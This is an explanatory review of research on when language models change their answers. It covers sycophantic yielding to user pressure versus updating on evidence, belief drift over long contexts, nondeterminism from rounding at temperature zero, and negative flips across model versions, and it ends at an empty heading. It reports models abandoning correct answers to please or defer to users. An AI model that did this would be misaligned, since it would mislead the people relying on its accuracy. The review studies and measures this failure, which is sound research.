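A useful test has to measure both how often a model gives in without reason and how often it changes its answer when it should. If a test measured only resistance to objections, a program that always repeated its first answer would get a perfect score, even though it would ignore every correction, however good the evidence.

### Two rates instead of one

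Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure these separately:

yielding rate = (correct answers that become wrong after pressure) / (all correct first answers),

correction rate = (wrong answers that become correct after evidence) / (all wrong first answers).

Three imaginary models show why both are needed.

| Imaginary model | Yielding rate (%) | Correction rate (%) |
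|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts whatever it is told | 100 | 100 |
| Changes mainly for evidence | 10 | 80 |

Identifying a model that changes its answers mainly in response to evidence requires measuring both how often it gives in to unfounded objections and how often it accepts valid corrections. A model that never changes its answers would score best on the first measure alone, and one that accepts every objection would score best on the second alone.

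Ma and colleagues tested four small open models on common misconceptions, obscure facts, true-or-false claims and mathematics problems. To apply pressure, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" The evidence was a short text supporting the correct answer, presented either as a reference note or as the user's own claim. These are the averages before any further training.

| Model | Yielding rate (%) | Correction rate, reference note (%) | Correction rate, user's claim (%) |
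|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

The rates behind these averages varied widely by task. Three of the models gave up 91 to 97% of their correct answers on true-or-false claims, while Qwen3-8B gave up only 4% on mathematics. The study had no matched control, so the pressure may not have caused all of these changes. A model that readily accepts any note would also score well on the correction rate, because every note supported the correct answer.

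### Training a model to hold firm

Ma and colleagues then trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. In one setting, the preferred replies kept a correct answer under pressure. In another, they switched to the correct answer after evidence was presented. A joint setting used both kinds of example.

Training against pressure could also make a model much less likely to correct its mistakes. On true-or-false claims, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's yielding rate by 32.9 percentage points, but it also cut the correction rate by 53.7 points for reference notes and 48.9 points for users' claims. Training on evidence could make a model yield more often. On mathematics problems, it raised the same model's correction rate for reference notes by 15.0 points and its yielding rate by 11.7 points.

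One possible explanation is that the training against pressure rewarded keeping the first answer in every example, so a model could do well by learning never to change its answer. But this can't fully explain the result, because on obscure facts the same kind of training cut Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 41.9 points and raised its correction rates by about 10.

Training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, at least one of the two correction rates also fell, though some losses were small, such as a fall of 3.0 points alongside a 26.6-point drop in yielding. Joint training helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations it still improved one measure while worsening another. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely yielded before training against pressure, yielded more on all four question sets afterward.

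### Do the two behaviours share components?

The trade-off would be easier to understand if a model used the same internal parts to respond to pressure and to evidence. Ma and colleagues looked for such parts among the models' neurons (individual computing units) and attention heads (parts that draw information from earlier text). They estimated how much each one contributed when a user's message changed

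log [p(correct answer) / p(wrong answer)].

Researchers listed the 50 neurons that contributed most under pressure and the 50 that contributed most after evidence. Depending on the model and question set, the two lists shared 38 to 90% of their neurons, compared with less than 0.03% for lists chosen at random. Pressure and evidence also shifted the models' activations in similar directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.40 to 0.84.

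These components affect the answers. On obscure facts, copying the activations of the 5,000 highest-ranked components from a run with pressure or evidence into a run without it reproduced 63 to 85% of the shift. Copying the activations of random components reproduced almost none of it.

The case for a shared mechanism is weaker, because random selection is an easy comparison to beat. Some components may help express any change of answer, whatever its cause. Pressure and evidence also both add a second message to the conversation, and that alone could shift the activations in a common direction. A neutral second message would have controlled for this.

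Ma and colleagues also tried to separate the behaviours by removing what the two directions had in common before steering the models. The number of settings that improved both correction rates without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. The gains were small. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting raised the correction rate for users' claims by 1.5 points, or about one question.

### Deference as in-context updating

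Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a model adopts a user's false belief through the same process it applies to any new information in its context window, but gives the user's word too much weight. They call this general process in-context updating.

One study gave multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), and kept the questions that the models answered correctly. For each question, the prompts then endorsed the same wrong option but attributed it to different sources. Models followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer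 usually sided with the source.

An unsupported claim still had somewhat more influence when the user presented it as their own than when they attributed it to a friend or a stranger.

#### Who sees the answer

If models agree in order to please the user, they should agree less when the user can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both cases. The models passed comprehension checks and used the information about the audience in a separate task where it affected their score, so they hadn't simply ignored the instructions.

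This is decent evidence that the models weren't deliberately trying to please whoever was watching. But in both conditions, the researchers told the models that only factual accuracy, not the user's approval, affected their score. This may have removed the incentive to please even when the user could see the answer. A habit of agreement learned in training could also persist without an audience.

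#### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5

Shapira and colleagues next compared how often models adopted a suggested answer when it came from a user and when it came from a source described as trustworthy. In half of the cases, the suggested answer was correct and the model's first answer was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer (%) | Adopted the trusted source's answer (%) |
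|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78 | 98 |

Opus 5 looks much better on a test of sycophancy, and it barely responded to users' opinions in Huang and Zhang's experiments. But it also rarely accepted the trusted source's answers, while Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of them, including the wrong ones. Neither pattern is clearly right, since the best response depends on how reliable the source is and how confident the model was to begin with.

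A model that is more confident in its answers will resist everyone more, which could explain the difference between the two. Shapira and colleagues therefore also tested each model with and without methods meant to reduce sycophancy, such as a prompt warning it not to defer to the user. These methods reduced deference to the user, but they also made the models adopt the trusted source's answers less often. The two reductions had a correlation of about 0.9 across the tests.

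#### Removing a thousand weights

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B:

1. Shapira and colleagues collected 512 cases in which each model had given in to a user.
2. They estimated which weights most increased the probability of those replies.
3. They excluded weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions.
4. They set 1,000 of the remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million.

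On new questions, Llama's rate of giving in fell from 57.4% to 37.5% and Qwen's from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. General abilities mostly stayed close to their original level, although Qwen lost 3.6 points on one broad knowledge test.

The models also became less responsive to reliable sources, which were not used to choose the weights. The table shows how much a claim changed the log-odds of the answer it supported.

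| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source suggests the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Suppressing deference reduced the useful effect by 53% in Llama and the harmful one by only 35%. In Qwen, it reduced the useful effect by 25% and the harmful one by 42%. The two behaviours therefore seem to be linked in both models, but Llama loses more of the useful effect than Qwen does.

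When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 30 to 39% of the chosen weights matched the original set. The match was 70 to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples, and about 1% when they selected weights based on factual recall. The mechanisms appear to partly overlap. Removing the weights had no consistent effect on excessive praise or emotional validation, so this account may apply only to factual answers.

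### Approval or evidence?

The main rival view is that models seek approval because developers trained them on human preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which Itai Shapira also co-wrote, showed how such training can amplify agreement. The two views are partly compatible, since models might learn to use claims in their context during early training, and preference training might then make them overweight claims from users. This explanation fits Yao and colleagues' finding that base models already follow a professor more than an unreliable source.

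One result in the October study is hard to explain if models change their answers only in response to evidence. Some prompts expressed only a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option. A wish is not evidence about a fact, yet Qwen gave in to wishes 73.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the standard opinions and doubts. Llama gave in about equally often to both. The models may have treated a wish as an instruction, in which case they were not updating on evidence, but not necessarily seeking approval either.

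Prompting Llama to check whether the user's claims were correct lowered its rate of giving in to the user's wishes from 57.7% to 4.3%. For the standard opinions and doubts, the rate fell less, from 57.4% to 21.8%. This suggests that the response to a user's wishes is at least partly separable from the response to their beliefs.

A better test would vary the evidence and the reward independently. Researchers could tell the model that the user and a stranger are equally accurate, then tell it that its score depends on either correctness or the user's satisfaction. If models only update on evidence, their answers should change with the stated accuracy but not with the scoring rule. If they seek approval, they should agree with the user more when the score depends on satisfaction. Running the test on versions saved before and after preference training would show whether the training increases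 the influence of users in particular or of every source.

### When good evidence points to a wrong answer

Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the evidence available at the time, whereas Ma and colleagues count a correction only if the final answer is correct. The two standards can conflict even for an ideal reasoner.

Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answer to each of 1,000 two-option questions, and 700 of its answers are correct. An independent source is right 90% of the time. The source contradicts 70 of the model's correct answers and 270 of its wrong ones. The model can't tell these apart, so its best policy is to switch in all 340 cases. This raises its accuracy from 70% to 90%, although 70 of the switches are negative flips.

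A test limited to cases where the model's first answer is correct and the source's claim is wrong would contain only those 70 cases. The ideal reasoner would accept the source's claim every time and get the worst possible score. If the claims instead came from a user who was right only half the time, the model should keep all its answers, and every switch would be a mistake in judgement even if it happened to produce the right answer.

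Correctness is still a good way to judge a policy over many representative cases, though it is a poor way to judge a single switch. For example, if switching whenever a certain source disagrees lowers accuracy, the system should give that source less weight.

Credible evidence is harder to identify outside an experiment. In the October study, a user's claim that a lookup tool had returned an answer influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's own output did. Anyone who claims to have used a tool could therefore mislead a model that rightly trusts tools.

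### BASIL's Bayesian test

Many questions, including most moral ones, have no agreed answer to check an update against. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) instead test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. They ask the model separately for the probability of a hypothesis X, of some evidence E if X is true, and of E if X is false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should assign to X after learning E.

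Suppose a model gives an action a 40% chance of being socially acceptable. It also says that a certain fact would have a probability of 60% if the action were acceptable and 30% if it were not. After learning the fact, its probability should be

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.57.

An estimate of 70% from the model would be an overreaction of 13 points. Atwell and colleagues then repeat the question, adding that either a named third party or the user believes the action is acceptable. The third-party version controls for the information in the opinion, so any further shift in the user version comes from attributing the opinion to the user.

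All six models tested moved further towards the opinion when it was the user's. The extra shift ranged from 0.07 in log-odds for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama model. These shifts would move a model from 50% to about 52% and 76%, respectively. The result agrees with the October study, where users also had more influence than a neutral third party, but it doesn't show why.

A user's opinion can accidentally make a model's answer more Bayesian. If the model in the example had underreacted and said 45%, an opinion that pushed it to 55% would have reduced its error from 12 points to 2. Atwell and colleagues found that opinions reduced error when models had underreacted and increased it when they had overreacted. The second result follows from arithmetic, because it covers cases in which the model's estimate was already too high and then rose. Across all cases, the effect on error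 was small and went in both directions.

BASIL's test also assumes that a user's view carries no weight as evidence, since the 57% standard takes account of the fact but not of anyone's opinion. That is reasonable for a bare opinion on a moral question, but not when the user has relevant knowledge. Like the martingale property, the test checks whether beliefs are consistent, not whether they are accurate.

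Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model to prefer probabilities closer to its own Bayesian calculation. Its total shift towards the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.70. Fine-tuning the model on its most consistent answers reduced the extra effect of an opinion coming from the user from 1.16 to 0.12, but largely because the model shifted much further towards third parties' opinions.

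### Keeping, revising and ignoring

A puzzle with fixed rules removes any doubt about what counts as evidence. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark built from two such puzzles. The model has to work out a hidden rule about triples of numbers in one and find a fault in an electrical circuit in the other. After each clue, it has to list every hypothesis that is still possible, and a program checks the list.

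Suppose the candidate rules are "ascending order" and "sum greater than 10", and the model learns that 3, 8, 1 fits the hidden rule. Only "sum greater than 10" remains. If a later message corrects that clue and says the triple doesn't fit, the model should drop "sum greater than 10" and restore "ascending order". BeliefTrack counts three kinds of failure:

- **Failed Stay:** the clues add nothing new, but the model fails to keep the correct list.
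- **Failed Update:** a correction changes the correct list, but the model doesn't reach the new one.
- **Failed Isolation:** the model gives the correct list without irrelevant text, but fails when the conversation adds praise, an authority's opinion or time pressure.

Xu and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, where the reward was the number of hypotheses in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either list. A list containing only two of the three correct hypotheses would earn 2/3. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on the number puzzle.

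| Qwen3.5-9B | Failed Stay (%) | Failed Update (%) | Failed Isolation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 |
| Prompt explaining how to track beliefs | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
| Trained on the number puzzle | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| Trained only on the circuit puzzle | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 |

The rates are high partly because a case counts as a failure if any of several runs fails. With three independent runs, a 20% chance of failure in each would give a rate of 49%. The improvement from training is still large, averaging 70.9% across models and puzzles, and some of it carried over to the other puzzle. The models also became better at ignoring irrelevant text, although the training examples contained none.

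These results are more encouraging than those of Ma and colleagues, since training made models better at both keeping and revising their beliefs. One likely reason is that the reward depended on reaching the correct conclusion, not on whether the model had changed its answer. The puzzles also separate evidence from noise unusually clearly. In BeliefTrack, an authority's opinion is always irrelevant, and it was the most disruptive kind of noise, whereas in the October study an expert's opinion was a legitimate reason to update. Xu and colleagues checked that training preserved mathematical ability and general knowledge, but not whether the models would still update on a credible expert's opinion. They warn that a model that filters out too much could miss legitimate feedback.

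Some failures to update happen after the model has registered the new information. Qwen3.5-9B sometimes ranked a hypothesis first when asked directly but left it out of its list. *When Context Changes* (2026) reports a similar gap. Researchers could recover the current value of a fact from a model's activations even though the model answered with an old one. Redirecting the model's attention to the current value corrected most of these errors without further training.

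### Drift as context accumulates

A model's views can also shift over a long session without any one decisive objection. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which their choice of tool implied a view.

| Stated views changed (%) | After debate | After reading | After research |
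|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

The debates covered moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe, while the reading and research covered politics, so differences between the columns could come from the topic as well as the activity. Models' stated views and their actions also changed by different amounts. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its stated views but 40.0% of its choices in the tasks. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, their stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, while their choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

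Some of these changes may have been warranted, since a debate can contain good arguments. Others may have happened by chance, which can't be ruled out because the figures have no matched control. The researchers also chose safety requests on which two models disagreed, and such requests may be borderline for both.

Predictable drift from one-sided reading is harder to justify. If a model could foresee that a conservative book would move it to the right and a progressive one to the left, the martingale property would require it to allow for those shifts before reading. Longer extracts generally caused larger shifts for the conservative books that Geng and colleagues examined, while any shift from the progressive books usually came early.

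Assistants that remember their users face a related problem, because they must track changes in a user's views without causing them. For *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) built 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, in which users' opinions stay the same, respond to new evidence, or contradict earlier statements. Some sessions test whether the model nudges the user towards a different view. Of the seven models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, those that adapted most to the user were poor at resisting drift, while those that kept closest to the facts missed legitimate changes in the user's views.

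## Answer changes between runs, wordings and model versions

A model can also change its answer when nobody has objected or supplied new evidence. The software may pick different tokens, the hardware may round the same calculation differently, or the user may word the question another way. When developers replace a model with another version, many answers change at once.

### Repeated runs

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of AI agents that use a scientific simulator, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the same 200 questions four times. On 59% of the questions, the model was right in some runs and wrong in others. Its total score had a standard deviation of only 4.1 percentage points across runs, because gains on some questions mostly offset losses on others.

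The 59% depends on the number of runs. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 34% chance of giving both right and wrong answers in four runs, and a 65% chance in ten.

Many developers report only how much the total score varies between runs. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred family of models, reports three runs of every benchmark, with almost 90% of the scores varying by less than a point. The least stable benchmark, which has just 100 questions, had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, but warns that a model can be consistently wrong.

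Some models give much more consistent answers across runs than others. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models each predicted 340 people's answers to two survey questions ten times. Agreement between runs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash but only 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini.

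A majority vote over several runs makes answers steadier, but it can take many runs. If a model gives one of two answers 60% of the time, two single runs disagree 48% of the time. Two majority votes over 11 runs each still disagree 37% of the time. With 101 runs each, they disagree about 4% of the time. The vote settles on the model's more common answer, whether or not it is correct.

### Rounding errors at temperature zero

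Identical prompts often produce different text even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

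The answer one user gets can depend on how busy the server is. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that this causes more of the variation between runs than the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which is a common explanation. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests usually produces exactly the same output.

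*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times on standard software, produced 80 different completions. Software that added numbers in the same order for every batch size produced only one completion, but it ran more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another widely used serving program, adopted this solution.

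Rounding changes the chosen token only when the top two candidates are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same text both alone and in a batch of 32. The most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), all of them among the 4.3% of positions where the top two scores were closest. When they ran the text alone twice as a matched control, no token changed.

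Even this low rate can affect many answers. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 300-token answer would have a 43% chance of at least one change, and everything after the first change could differ too.

More precise arithmetic reduces the changes that batching causes. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared three number formats on one graphics processor, batching changed 320 tokens with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use. It changed 45 with the more precise float16 and none with the 32-bit float32.

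Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how the accuracy of four models at temperature zero varied across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With bfloat16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.2 points. With float32, the standard deviation was zero. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.0 points with bfloat16 and 0.1 points with float32. Long reasoning increases the variation, because a change in an early token can alter the reasoning that follows.

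Calculating in float32 takes roughly twice the memory and computation. Yuan and colleagues save memory by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 for each calculation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained models to leave wider gaps between the top two tokens. On school mathematics problems, this reduced the share of outputs that differed between batch sizes from 53.8% to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

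A quick test can easily miss the effect of batching on a model's scores. In one of the models tested, batching never affected the scores for texts of 512 tokens. For texts of 384 tokens, it affected the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of positions with batches of 8 or 16, and at none with batches of 32.

A model can repeat the same answer on every run even when it rates another answer almost as likely, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic output altogether. But sampling doesn't avoid rounding errors. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that they also shift the probabilities from which the software samples.

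### Wording and option order

Neither temperature zero nor repeated sampling removes the effect of wording, because every run uses the same words. Suppose a model would give the correct one of two options a probability of 55% if order had no effect, but being listed first multiplies an option's odds by 1.5. The correct option then gets 65% when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly in the first case and incorrectly in the second. Averaging the log-odds from both orders recovers the 55%.

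Small changes in wording greatly affected how often Llama3.1-8B withdrew its wrong answers in Yang and Jia's study. Gemma also changed some of its hidden first answers in Kumaran and colleagues' no-information baseline, where the advice was masked.

Changes to the input can also make a model less consistent from run to run. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) tested how consistently three open models estimated anxiety and depression scores from speech transcripts. Replacing accurate transcripts with automatic ones, which contain recognition errors, barely affected the consistency of Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B, but sharply reduced that of Llama-3.1-8B, which was already less consistent.

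Researchers need to repeat each version of a question to separate the effect of wording from chance. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives models the same political questionnaire four times in each of three languages and reports the shift between languages alongside the variation between runs.

### Replacing the model

When a developer replaces a model, churn is the share of inputs on which the old and new versions disagree. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) show that accuracy is a poor measure of churn. For example, an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91% on a yes-or-no task may correct 1% of the answers and leave the rest unchanged, for a churn of 1%, or it may correct all of the old version's errors and make new ones on 9% of the inputs, for a churn of 19%.

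The negative flip rate is the share of all answers that change from correct to wrong between versions. If an old version answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 850 correctly, but 60 answers change from correct to wrong, the negative flip rate is 6%.

| | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 90 |

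The update produces 110 positive flips and raises accuracy by 5 percentage points. Papers such as *Positive-Congruent Training* divide the number of negative flips by all questions, which gives a negative flip rate of 6%. Others divide by the 800 questions that the old version got right, which gives 7.5%. Churn is at least 17%, and would be 26% if the new version gave a different wrong answer to each of the 90 questions that both versions got wrong.

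Some negative flips may be due to chance. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, two independent runs of the same version will produce about 160 apparent negative flips in 1,000 questions. Comparing two runs of the old version would help estimate how many flips are due to chance.

### Why equally accurate models disagree

Training favours models that make few errors overall, but it doesn't determine which questions they get wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate but disagreed on 10.4% of images. Replacing one with the other would cause negative flips, where the new model misclassifies an image the old one got right, on up to 5.2% of images without improving accuracy.

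*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) found the same with programs that analyse the grammar of sentences. Changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, caused negative flips on 3.4 to 3.7% of sentences. These flips made up about a tenth of the new version's errors.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues study this through the set of near-optimal models, which contains every model whose error rate is at most ε above that of a baseline model. Two models in the set can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so

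churn ≤ 2 × (baseline error rate) + ε

between the baseline and any other member. With an error rate of 10% and an ε of 1%, two nearly equivalent models could disagree on as many as 21% of cases.

Developers can anticipate which predictions an update might change by training several near-equivalent versions of a model on the original data and marking the cases on which they disagree. Researchers tested this method with a small neural network on income, credit and mortgage data. The marked cases made up 2 to 5% of the test cases but included 73 to 85% of the predictions that changed when 5% of the training data changed. The method caught a smaller share of the changes after an update that doubled the training data.

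### Training a new model to keep correct answers

In distillation, developers train a new model partly to reproduce the old model's outputs. This reduces negative flips but can also teach the new model the old one's mistakes. *Positive-Congruent Training* therefore introduced focal distillation, which penalises differences from the old model more heavily on examples that the old model got right. In the most effective version, the penalty was six times as heavy on those examples as on the others.

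When the old and new image classifiers had the same design, focal distillation reduced the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and raised the error rate from 30.3% to 30.5%. When the new model was larger, distillation reduced the negative flip rate from 4.9% to 2.9% and raised the error rate from 25.9% to 26.5%. This reduced the larger model's 4.4-point accuracy gain by about 0.7 points.

Ensembles, which average the outputs of several models, reduced flips further. With 16 networks in both the old and the new ensemble, the negative flip rate was 1.7%. Averaging reduces the influence of each network's random starting weights. It also improved accuracy by about 4 points, but an ensemble of 16 takes about 16 times the computation of a single network. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) point out in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* that the old model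 must be an ensemble too, so the method cannot help if developers have already deployed a single model.

Adam and colleagues instead keep both models and use the new model's answer only when that model is more confident than the old one. This cannot add negative flips, because the system gives the old model's answer whenever it doesn't give the new one's. If both models are perfectly calibrated, the system is at least as accurate as the new model. Poor calibration can make the system keep too many old answers, and running it requires running both models.

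#### Compatibility adapters

Developers often adapt a large language model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. When the underlying model changes, they have to train a new adapter. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, add a step that makes the updated system behave more like the old one:

1. They train an ordinary adapter for the new model.
2. They make a copy and continue training it on the same task.
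3. Wherever the copy predicts the correct next token, they train it to match the new model's probabilities.
4. Wherever it predicts a wrong token, they train it to match the old model's probabilities.

The old model is needed only during training, so users' requests take no extra computation. The table shows results on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, and on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Negative flip rates are shares of all questions.

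| Update and task | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | New accuracy with MUSCLE (%) | Negative flips (%) | Negative flips with MUSCLE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.7 | 72.9 | 79.5 | 10.3 | 6.1 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 69.8 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 30.0 | 48.2 | 50.7 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4 | 30.0 | 27.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

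MUSCLE worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. In the Llama update on HellaSwag, it reduced negative flips by 41%, but the higher accuracy alone would account for more than half of that reduction. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy improved because the adapter combined knowledge from both models. When the old model was very weak, as in the last row, matching it lowered accuracy and prevented almost no flips. They didn't test updates that change the model's token vocabulary, such as the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

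### Predicting which answers will regress

If developers could predict negative flips, they could send risky questions to the old model or to a person. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that predict these flips in five updates of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, served as an extreme case. They ran each question once on each version at temperature zero.

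The simplest warning sign of a negative flip is low confidence in the new model's answer. The last column of the table gives the chance that this sign ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. Guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover the five updates.

| Benchmark | Correct answers lost (%) | Score for low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 25–29 | 0.82–0.85 |
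| GPQA (multiple choice) | 29–47 | 0.65–0.74 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3–24 | 0.62–0.78 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5–55 | 0.57–0.68 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10–25 | 0.42–0.80 |
| MBPP (programming) | 10–14 | 0.62–0.79 |

These losses occurred even though accuracy rose in every case but one. The update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 14 points, but Gemma 2 got wrong a quarter of the questions that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, particularly on GPQA, where accuracy was close to the 25% expected by chance.

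Sheng and Lu also tested signals that compare the two versions. One, likelihood drift, measures how much more probability the new model assigns to its own answer than the old model does. Adding it to confidence improved predictions in three of the five updates on MATH and four of the five on MBPP, but it helped little on GSM8K. They suggest that confidence works well when an answer is a single choice but less well for a long program, which can look fluent throughout and still contain an error. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single signal.

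The scores in the table also depend on knowing which of the old answers were correct. Without that knowledge, the scores for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

Sheng and Lu tested three combinations of update and benchmark, sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only Gemma on HumanEval clearly improved. This recovered 5 of the 17 correct answers lost in the update and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a net gain of three questions out of 164, with a signal chosen after seeing the results. For Qwen on GSM8K, a signal that measures how far the two versions' token probabilities differ recovered 27% of the lost answers but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because it also replaced correct new answers with wrong old ones.

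The study covers models from 2023 to 2025 that answered without a separate reasoning phase. The signals also require access to a model's internal probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

### When keeping old answers keeps old errors

Researchers disagree about whether a new model should repeat its predecessor's mistakes. Adam and colleagues call a change from one wrong answer to another benign. Echterhoff and colleagues count it as an inconsistency, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. For example, staff who know that a program misreads a certain form can check that form by hand, but they could miss a new mistake elsewhere.

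Keeping an error has this benefit only if users know about the error and can handle it. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method could transfer the old model's biases, but they didn't test whether it does. A low negative flip rate wouldn't detect transferred biases, because it counts only questions that the old model got right.

Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, shows that teaching a system to recognise unanswerable questions can also make it lose correct answers. The system answered questions about images and was meant to choose "none of the above" when a question had no valid answer. One existing method lowered accuracy on 5,626 answerable questions by only 0.37 points, because the 41 wrong answers it fixed offset most of the 62 correct answers it lost. Zhang's method, ReFrain, leaves the original model unchanged and only replaces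 some of its answers with "none of the above". With a limit of 0.5% on lost answers in the data used to tune it, ReFrain lost 8 correct answers and recognised more of the unanswerable questions (74% compared with 65%).

ReFrain can never fix a wrong answer to an answerable question, because it can only replace it with "none of the above". On a separate set of 912 answerable questions, ReFrain made no correct answers wrong and fixed no errors, while the existing method made 7 correct answers wrong and fixed 13 errors. A rule that forbade every negative flip would have rejected the existing method despite its net gain of 6 correct answers.

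## What a revision costs and when to make one

A better answer can still leave people worse off when it replaces an earlier one. If a travel assistant recommends one city and then another, a user who has paid for a nonrefundable hotel in the first city loses that money even if the second is the better choice. The cost of changing a decision is the loss that the switch itself causes, apart from any loss from being wrong.

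### Who pays for a change

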